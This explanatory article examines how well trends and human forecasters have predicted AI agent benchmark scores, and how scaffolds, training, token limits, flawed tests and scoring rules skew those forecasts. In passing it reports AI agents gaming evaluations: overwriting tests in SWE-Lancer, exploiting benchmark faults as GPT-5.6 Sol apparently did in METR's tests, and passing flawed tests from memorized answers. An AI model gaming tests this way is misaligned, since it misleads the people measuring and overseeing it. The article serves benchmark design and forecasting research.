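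In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. Part of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), where agents' estimated success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore still only two or three hours when METR's chart showed a horizon of a work week.

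Some of that gap may arise because OpenAI's tasks belong to researchers who know the project, while METR times newcomers. If newcomers need 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own software, two hours of an insider's work would be 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. That ratio comes from only a few issues, so it may not apply at OpenAI.

The growth rates are also closer than Naam's argument suggests, at least at 50% success. Fitting an S-curve to OpenAI's four figures gives a horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, so the horizon doubled about every five months. Four figures are too few for a precise estimate, though, and Naam's comparison uses 80% success, where OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

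## How accurate have human forecasters been about agent benchmarks?

People who forecast by judgement can use information that a fitted trend leaves out, such as which benchmarks companies are working hardest to improve. The largest test of whether this helps is a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered it (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

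For the four questions about agents, respondents forecast the best score by 31 December 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and RE-Bench. The organisers showed them the best score so far on each. On SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, a system could not have several answers graded and keep the best one, because people doing the same work would not get that chance.

According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% of respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, so they were not a cross-section of the public. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

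### Thirteen forecasts and their results

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had questions on the same benchmarks. In December 2024, five users answering Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* gave a median forecast of 79.8% for the end of 2025. Two months later, Harvard's AI Safety Student Team posted the same question as Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), and ten people gave a median of 94.2%. Users forecast a date in Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024). An older question, Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024), was about the original SWE-bench.

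On Manifold, a prediction market, traders bet on ranges of scores, and the price of a range is roughly the probability they give it. Early in 2025, traders in *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* gave a 21% chance to 70–80%, the range the best score ended up in. In *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, they gave a 58% chance to scores above 85%. A third market, *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, covered RE-Bench. All three markets were tiny. The Manifold medians below are interpolated within the ranges.

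The table also includes *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It predicts scores for the middle of that year. Figures in brackets show the middle half of the forecast distribution. Results for the end of 2025 are the ones AI Digest accepted for its survey.

| Question | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median | Result | Error |
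|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SWE-bench, before 2025 | Metaculus, 25 people | 2024 | 30.9% (29.4–34.8) | 29.4% | 1.5 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Metaculus, 5 people | December 2024 | 79.8% (74.5–85.4) | 80.9% | 1 point too low |
| Same | AI Digest survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Same | Manifold | By February 2025 | About 86% | 80.9% | 5 points too high |
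| Same | Metaculus, 10 people | February 2025 | 94.2% (90.5–96.9) | 80.9% | 13 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
| Date of 75% on SWE-bench Verified | Metaculus, 11 people | From August 2024 | 2 August 2025 (March 2025 to May 2026) | 12 June 2025 | 7 weeks too late |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
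| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Same | Manifold | By February 2025 | About 74% | 72.6% | 1 point too high |
| OSWorld, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 65% | 60.8% | 4 points too high |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| Same | Manifold | January 2025 | About 1.28 | 1.13 | 0.15 too high |

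Eight of these forecasts expected too much progress and five expected too little. The small error in the top row is not very impressive. The lower end of the range almost equals the final result, probably because forecasters had already seen that score and were guessing whether anyone would beat it by year's end.

The survey's RE-Bench forecast nearly matched the reported score, but that score is an uncertain measure of the best available performance. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. Some respondents also forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks, probably because they had not considered that there was a maximum.

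### Too high on software repair, too low on hacking

Respondents had sensible reasons to expect a high score on SWE-bench Verified. Companies were competing on it, reasoning models seemed well suited to it, and benchmark scores often climb quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI still finds it slightly puzzling that the best score stopped near 80%. Flawed tasks don't seem to explain this, since 87% of the tasks were solved by at least one model in Epoch AI's own runs.

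In time, the forecast was not far off, because models passed 88% roughly two to six months after the deadline.

The organisers unknowingly gave respondents an outdated top score for Cybench. They listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 35%, but a US government institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. If respondents had predicted the same 27-point gain from the correct starting score, their median forecast would have been 72% instead of 62%, and the error would have been about half as large.

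Respondents' written explanations suggest two other causes. Some people called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Anthropic published them anyway. The 82% is Opus 4.5's score on 39 of the 40 tasks, of which it solved 32. (Anthropic's figure of 89% for the same model covers only 35 tasks.)

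### Which OSWorld?

The survey's forecast for computer use was 13 points too low, but the size of the miss depends on which version of OSWorld is used. In July 2025 the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks and released the new version as OSWorld-Verified. Epoch AI points out that if errors in the original benchmark made some tasks impossible, fixing them would raise scores even if models had not improved.

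Few systems have published scores on both versions. The table combines the survey's records with figures that traders collected in the comments on Manifold.

| System | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 12.2% | – |
| OSCAR with GPT-4o, best at the end of 2024 | 24.5% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26–28% | About 36% |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent | 33–36% | About 31% |
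| OpenAI's updated Operator | 42.9% | – |
| CoAct-1, August 2025 | 60.8% | – |
| Result accepted for the end of 2025 | – | 72.6% |
| Computer science students | 72.4% | – |

The new version was easier for Claude and slightly harder for OpenAI's agent, so no fixed correction can convert scores on one version into scores on the other. If CoAct-1's 60.8% was the best score on the original tasks, the survey's median of 60% was almost exactly right.

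Lifland, who decided how to resolve the survey's questions, at first agreed with a trader that the new version should not count. He planned to ask the benchmark's developers for a score on the original version or to estimate one. Even so, AI Digest's final result, corrected from 66.3%, was above 70%. A forecaster in January 2025 could not have known that the tasks would change or which version would count.

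*AI 2027*'s forecast of 65% for mid-2025 was slightly too high for the original tasks. But *Checking in on AI-2027* treats the benchmark's two versions as interchangeable and concludes that the predictions for August came true in September, only weeks late.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. That figure covers agent benchmarks along with things such as revenue, company valuations and computing power. It also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75%, but seven of them are about computing power.

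*AI 2027* forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, with Claude Opus 4.1. That is less than a fifth of the predicted gain. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* puts the starting score at about 65% and the later one at 75%, which would be half of the gain needed to reach 85%.

A similar disagreement affects the Metaculus question about when a model would reach 75%. Metaculus resolved it to 12 June 2025, which made the median forecast of 2 August seven weeks too late. By the AI Futures Project's count, no model had reached 75% by then, so the forecast may have been too early instead.

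The forecasters also grade their own forecast for METR's 80% time horizon. The horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as on a central path from their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they published, which contained an error. The lower figure is the fairer grade, because the graph is what readers saw in April 2025.

By the spring of 2026, AI Futures Project was underestimating progress rather than overestimating it. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that agentic coding had improved faster than expected over the previous three to five months. Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland had each estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, and they shortened their estimates to 4 and 4.5 months.

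### Did people do better than a trend line?

The survey's human forecasts were not clearly more accurate than the statistical forecasts by Pimpale's team, which cover three of the same benchmarks at almost the same date. The survey medians for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench were slightly further from the results than the team's high-elicitation forecasts of 87% and 66%. Survey respondents did better on RE-Bench, with a forecast of 1.1 against the team's 0.73, but the team had assumed a simple scaffold, while the survey allowed a great deal of elicitation.

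On OSWorld, simple extrapolations depend heavily on the choice of curve. The best score doubled from 12.2% to 24.5% in about eight months of 2024. A straight line through those two points gives 43% for the end of 2025, an S-curve gives 54%, and continued doubling gives 69%. The accepted result was 72.6%, so the survey median of 60% was closer than the straight line or the S-curve. Continued doubling was closest, but few forecasters would have chosen it in advance because it implies scores above 100% by the middle of 2026.

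OpenAI announced its model o3 partway through the survey, so we can compare people who had seen its scores with those who had not. The clearest effect was on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, where o3 raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards, so seeing the new score made forecasts more accurate, but people overreacted to it.

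The overall ranking also suggests that seeing o3's scores helped. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) puts Kokotajlo 41st of 413 forecasters and eighth of the 138 who answered before the announcement. So 33 of the 40 people ahead of him (83%) answered after it, compared with 67% of everyone ranked. But the ranking covers every question, including mathematics and revenue, so it doesn't show that seeing the scores improved forecasts about agents. On SWE-bench Verified, seeing them may have made forecasts worse. The median forecast was too high, even though some people who gave lower forecasts had started from an old record of 55% instead of o3's reported 72%.

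Forecasters could also do well without seeing o3's scores. Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey with forecasts she made a week before the announcement. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

### Did the stated ranges hold the results?

Respondents to the survey could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On RE-Bench, 86.6% of these ranges did contain it, and the shares were 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified, 85.8% for OSWorld and 70.0% for Cybench. Together, that is 456 of 552 ranges, or 83%. (The OSWorld share may refer to the earlier result of 66.3%.)

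The 552 ranges concern only four results, so they are weaker evidence of this apparently excellent calibration than 552 independent tests would be. If Opus 4.5 had solved many fewer Cybench tasks, dozens of ranges that missed would all have been correct. Only about four in ten respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

The Metaculus forecasts in the table come with narrower ranges, which should contain the result half the time. Two of the four did, and the one for the original SWE-bench missed by less than 0.1 points. The lower end of the Harvard group's range was 90.5%, almost ten points above the result, so these forecasters were too optimistic and too sure of themselves.

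Errors on different benchmarks are also correlated, because the same few models set the records. The results for both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench came from Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released only about five weeks before the deadline. If the release had slipped to January, both results would have been lower. Forecasters also share information. In February 2025, three people answering the survey's Cybench question on Metaculus had a median of 62.3%, almost the same as the full survey's median, so their error was almost the same too.

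Twelve of the 13 forecasts in the table are about models from 2025, and six are about SWE-bench Verified. If companies had put more effort into computer use that year and less into coding, many of the errors would have changed together. The table is therefore closer to one or two independent tests of forecasting skill than to 13.

### The forecasts for 2026

Most forecasts of METR's time horizon for 2026 had proved too low by that spring. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, they forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

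The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before it closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The public's median was already too low, and the other two medians allowed for very little progress in the remaining seven months. The question stays open until the end of 2026, but the record can only go up, so the experts' forecast can be at most 0.3 hours too high.

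The panel's medians match METR's long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days over the long run and every 143 days for models since 2024. If the 80% horizon doubles at the long-run rate, it rises from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.5 hours on 31 December. At the more recent rate, it reaches 5.2 hours. The panel either relied on the long-run trend or expected recent growth to slow.

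The experts' longer-range forecasts were more cautious than even the slow trend. They gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters' median was 2028. If the horizon doubled every 207 days from the record in April, it would reach eight hours in September 2027.

The scenario in *AI 2027* errs in the opposite direction. A central version of its path reaches an 80% horizon of about 120 hours (three work weeks) by the end of 2026, 35 times the experts' median. To get there from Mythos Preview's result on 8 May, the horizon would have to double every 45 days.

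On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because recent growth might be faster. In February, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

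If November reports that GPT-6 Astra can do about a work week's worth of work are correct, Cotra's January adjustment was in the right direction but too small, and the result is near the top of her range. For her revised guess of more than 100 hours to be right, the time horizon would have to at least double again by the end of the year. METR's new tasks make exact comparisons difficult, and Cotra had doubted that METR could measure horizons this long.

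AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. One of its questions is how fast METR's time horizon will double during the year. In March, prices in the Manifold market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of just under four months. That forecast may prove accurate, since the doubling time reported in November was roughly 110 days (about 3.6 months), but the question cannot resolve before 31 December.

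## What changes between a forecast and its result?

After a forecaster fits the relationship between a proxy and an agent benchmark, developers may change the scaffold, the training method or the amount of compute an agent can use. The benchmark's maintainers may also change its tasks or scoring. A forecaster can therefore be right about a model's general ability and still miss its agent score by a wide margin.

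### One model in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The scaffolds differ in what information they retain. In ARC Prize's standard scaffold, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

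| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference to Astra's score in the standard scaffold and almost none in the Provider Adapter, where Astra scores near the top of the scale at every setting. The gap between the two is 80 points at low effort and 36 points at maximum effort.

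OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

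A forecaster could not have used Sol's gain to predict Astra's. Adding the same 25 points to Astra's 62.7% gives 88%, and multiplying by the same factor of 2.9 gives an impossible 181%. (Sol's two scores are for the public games and Astra's are for a semi-private set, so the comparison is rough.)

News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different scaffolds. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's came from the standard one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists both scores in the same table and mentions Astra's different scaffold in a footnote. When both models used the standard scaffold, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, not 92.

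The choice of scaffold can also hide a difference between models. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, one with an extra training stage. In OpenHands, their usual scaffold for software repair, the extra stage raised the SWE-bench Verified score only from 71.3% to 71.9%. In five other scaffolds it added 8.6 points on average. A forecast that the extra training would make no difference would have looked right if tested only in OpenHands.

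Forecasts fitted to scores from a plain scaffold tend to underestimate the best a model can do, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores on SWE-bench Verified showed. A forecaster can make one prediction for a named scaffold with fixed memory settings and give a range for the best available scaffold. If the scaffold changes before the result arrives, the forecaster can make a rough correction by running several older models in both versions, since Sol and Astra show that one older model is not enough.

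### Training aimed at agent work

The extra stage is called midtraining because it comes between pre-training and post-training. In this stage, Singhal and colleagues trained the model on whole software projects, records of code changes and build logs. About a tenth of the data were transcripts of agents at work. They then gave the versions with and without midtraining the same short fine-tuning. The table shows the results for the 120-billion-parameter model after 65 billion tokens of midtraining.

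| Test | Without midtraining | With midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| Mathematics | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| Short coding problems | 80.8 | 79.6 |
| Common sense | 87.5 | 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, average of five scaffolds | 54.8 | 63.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, average of five scaffolds | 35.3 | 42.1 |

A forecaster who had only the four general scores would have expected agent performance to stay the same or fall slightly. (The team ran the general tests before fine-tuning and the agent tests after it.)

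Midtraining moved a smaller model's general and agent scores in opposite directions. At the learning rate the team chose for this model, 100 billion tokens of midtraining cut its score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 79.7 to 61.7. But after fine-tuning, the midtrained model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the version without midtraining in all six scaffolds, by 11.6 points on average. If other developers make similar trade-offs, that could help explain the negative correlations between general and agent tests in APTBench's appendix.

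Outsiders could hardly have predicted these gains, because they depended on details of the training. Without the agent transcripts, the smaller model's average gain shrank from 11.6 points to 1.8. In an earlier experiment, also training the model to predict the computer's output in the transcripts lowered its SWE-bench Verified score from 37.8% to 27.5%. Each comparison is a single run, but these differences are much larger than the point or two that may be noise.

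The post-training method also affects the result, even when the data stay the same. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) compared several methods of training small models on the same tasks in the same scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, the best method beat the next best by 3.9 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 3.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter one.

Differences in post-training don't always change which model is best. In *Before They Can Solve* (2026), three base models given identical fine-tuning solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The developers' own finished versions had public scores of 38.8%, 60.5% and 69.2%, which are 7 to 10 points higher but in the same order. Three models this far apart are easy to rank, though, and the developers may have used better scaffolds as well as better training.

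Post-training seems to help agents complete the tasks they start. Qin and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from two families on SWE-bench Verified. One base model edited and tested code in many of its runs but was poor at recovering from errors and completing the task. The other often kept exploring the project without making a useful edit. The post-trained models carried out the whole sequence of steps more reliably. But they ran in a different scaffold from the base models, so training may not account for all of the difference.

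When developers shift their effort towards agents, a forecast based on general scores will usually be too low. A forecast can be too high if the forecaster fits it to models with a lot of agent training and applies it to one with little. After a change in training method, a forecaster should refit the curve to models trained the new way. If there are too few such models, shifting the old curve by the average error on the first new ones is a reasonable stopgap.

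### How much computing the agent can use

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how agents' results change when they can use more tokens per task. On hacking tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. About 8% of these tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more.

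In AISI's data, an agent needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. A fixed token limit therefore stops agents on the longest tasks first. In one exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The token limit also affects the measured rate of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the past year, the trend in AISI's hacking horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For illustration, a trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months, AISI's earlier estimate at the lower limit, to about 2.9 months. Extending a trend measured at a low limit will therefore underestimate both what agents can do now with a higher limit and how fast they are improving.

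Extra computing also helps with some tasks other than agent tasks. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, results improved by about 22% with up to 5 million tokens. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, showed no such gain. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

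A forecaster can check whether a token limit is holding down a model's score by testing the same model with several limits. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, the result is only a lower bound. AISI's technical paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that even if the score levels off, the agent may have hit a limit on time or turns instead. The forecast should therefore specify the token, time and turn limits.

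### Tests that reject right answers or accept wrong ones

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's model o3 had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 tries. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%).

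In 49 of the 82, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a good fix that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for things that the description leaves out. One of these descriptions covers a single bug, but its tests check for three because the original programmers fixed all three at once. The other seven have miscellaneous faults.

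The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the record of 80.9% from the end of 2025 would be 97% of that maximum. This limit may be why several groups of human forecasters predicted scores that were too high, although Epoch AI had doubted that flawed tasks were the cause.

However, a model can pass a flawed test if it has already seen the answer. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth about 6 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, it knew from the project's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the description did not.

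Claude Fable 5 later scored 95.0%, leaving 25 problems unsolved, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI called flawed. It did so either by guessing what the tests required or by reproducing memorized solutions. The strict tests made forecasts too high in 2025, and exposure to the answers could make later forecasts too low, even if models' real skill develops as expected.

OpenAI's audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that are too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found agents can pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified problems with an incorrect fix.

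Zhu and colleagues also examined ten agent benchmarks. Seven had some tasks that an agent could pass without the skill being tested, or could not solve even with it. In seven, the scoring did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. The table gives some examples.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the tasks that are impossible on purpose | Up to 38 points too high |
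| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Tests miss errors that appear with other data shapes | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Scoring accepts irrelevant text and some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

An agent that does nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Some of the tasks are impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. For these, the scoring program checks only that the records are unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. A forecast curve that starts at zero would therefore be wrong for this benchmark, and a model that begins to use tools but makes mistakes could score lower than one that can't use them at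 all.

A forecaster can measure this floor by running a do-nothing agent, and can estimate the ceiling by having experts inspect the problems that every strong model fails. The curve then becomes

$$S = f + (c-f)\,\sigma(x)$$

where $f$ is the floor, $c$ is the ceiling and $x$ is the model's ability on the forecaster's scale. With a floor of 38% and a ceiling of 100%, a model halfway up the curve scores 69% instead of 50%. It also helps to read a sample of successful runs, since agents may exploit faults that a do-nothing agent doesn't reveal, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

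Fixing a fault in a benchmark can also make an old forecast wrong. When Zhu and colleagues corrected CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, they removed a 33-point overestimate. Anyone who had fitted a forecast to the old scores would have had to refit it.

### Full completion and partial credit

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces 108 long computer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. A program checks the result of each task against a list of about 27 requirements on average. If $s_i$ is the share of credit an agent earns on task $i$, and there are $N$ tasks, the two scores are, as *RSIAgent* (2026) defines them,

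$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i s_i \qquad\qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

The binary score counts only tasks with full credit. An agent that earned 90% of the credit on every task would have a partial score of 90 and a binary score of 0.

The next table adds a result from *Qwen-CUA* (2026) to those from XLANG Lab. Some agents could take several actions per step and others only one.

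| Agent | Partial score | Binary score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions | 54.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.5, several actions | 49.5 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action | 49.3 | 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action | 49.1 | 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions | 48.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-CUA | 48.4 | 18.5 |

No single formula can convert between partial scores and binary scores, which count only full completion. The last five agents have nearly the same partial score, but their binary scores range from 13.0 to 18.5. When both can take several actions per step, GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but a much lower binary score.

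Multiplying the success rates for individual requirements doesn't predict task completion either. If Opus 4.8 met each of 27 requirements independently 54.8% of the time, it would complete fewer than one task in ten million. It actually completed about one in five, so its successes must be concentrated in certain tasks.

In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra. The comparable figure for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%. Using Opus 4.8's June score of 20.6%, which excludes partial credit, would wrongly give a gain of 52 points in three months. Even the partial scores are not fully comparable, because OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark and only the 82 tasks that work offline. On those tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%.

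A forecast of full completion will look far too low if it is later checked against a score that gives partial credit. The reverse mistake makes a forecast look too high. Forecasters can prevent both by writing down the scoring rule, benchmark version, task list and number of attempts in advance. Developers could help by publishing the credit earned on each task, so that anyone could calculate either score.

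### Training on what the proxy measures

A proxy may also stop working once developers use it to choose training data. In LoCoDiff, one of the proxies in Singhal and colleagues' study, a model must reconstruct a file from a long history of edits. Part of the study's midtraining data had almost the same form, with the first version of a file, its edits in order and the final version.

On the proxy test, the smaller model reconstructed 1.3% of the files exactly after 10 billion tokens of midtraining without records of code edits, and 29.8% when such records made up half of the data. Agent scores rose much less in the main experiment, where these records made up only 3% of the data.

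| Midtraining tokens | LoCoDiff | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 60.7% | 55.8% | 22.6% |
| 100 billion | 21.5% | 64.1% | 57.4% | 22.5% |
| 500 billion | 26.8% | 64.5% | 62.8% | 23.6% |

Singhal and colleagues concluded that LoCoDiff and their other proxies did not track the results after fine-tuning closely enough to guide decisions about training. But the link may have been weak from the start, so this doesn't prove that training on similar data broke it. They also don't report agent scores for the model that got half its training data from code edits. A better test would measure the link across many training recipes, use the proxy to choose new recipes, and then measure the link again.

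Picking the best of many training recipes by proxy score leads to overestimates of the agent score, even if nobody trains on data that resemble the proxy. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with the agent score, and a team picks the best of 20 recipes. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average on the proxy but only about 0.9 on the agent benchmark, because part of its lead is luck. If the team then adds training data that resemble the proxy, even 0.9 may be too high.

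A team can reduce this problem by hiding a second proxy from the people who choose the data. It can also fine-tune each candidate briefly and run the agent benchmark itself. Singhal and colleagues tried this with 33 billion tokens of fine-tuning and compared the results with those from a full 100-billion-token run. The table shows how many points the larger model gained from 280 billion tokens of midtraining.

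| Benchmark | Gain after short fine-tuning | Gain after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | +6.0 | +4.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | +0.1 | −2.1 |

The short run correctly identified the two largest gains but got the direction wrong on two benchmarks, where the differences are small enough to be noise. It is a more direct test than LoCoDiff, but a team that picks its data from many short runs will also overestimate how well the winner performs. The team still needs at least one agent benchmark that it didn't use to make the choice.
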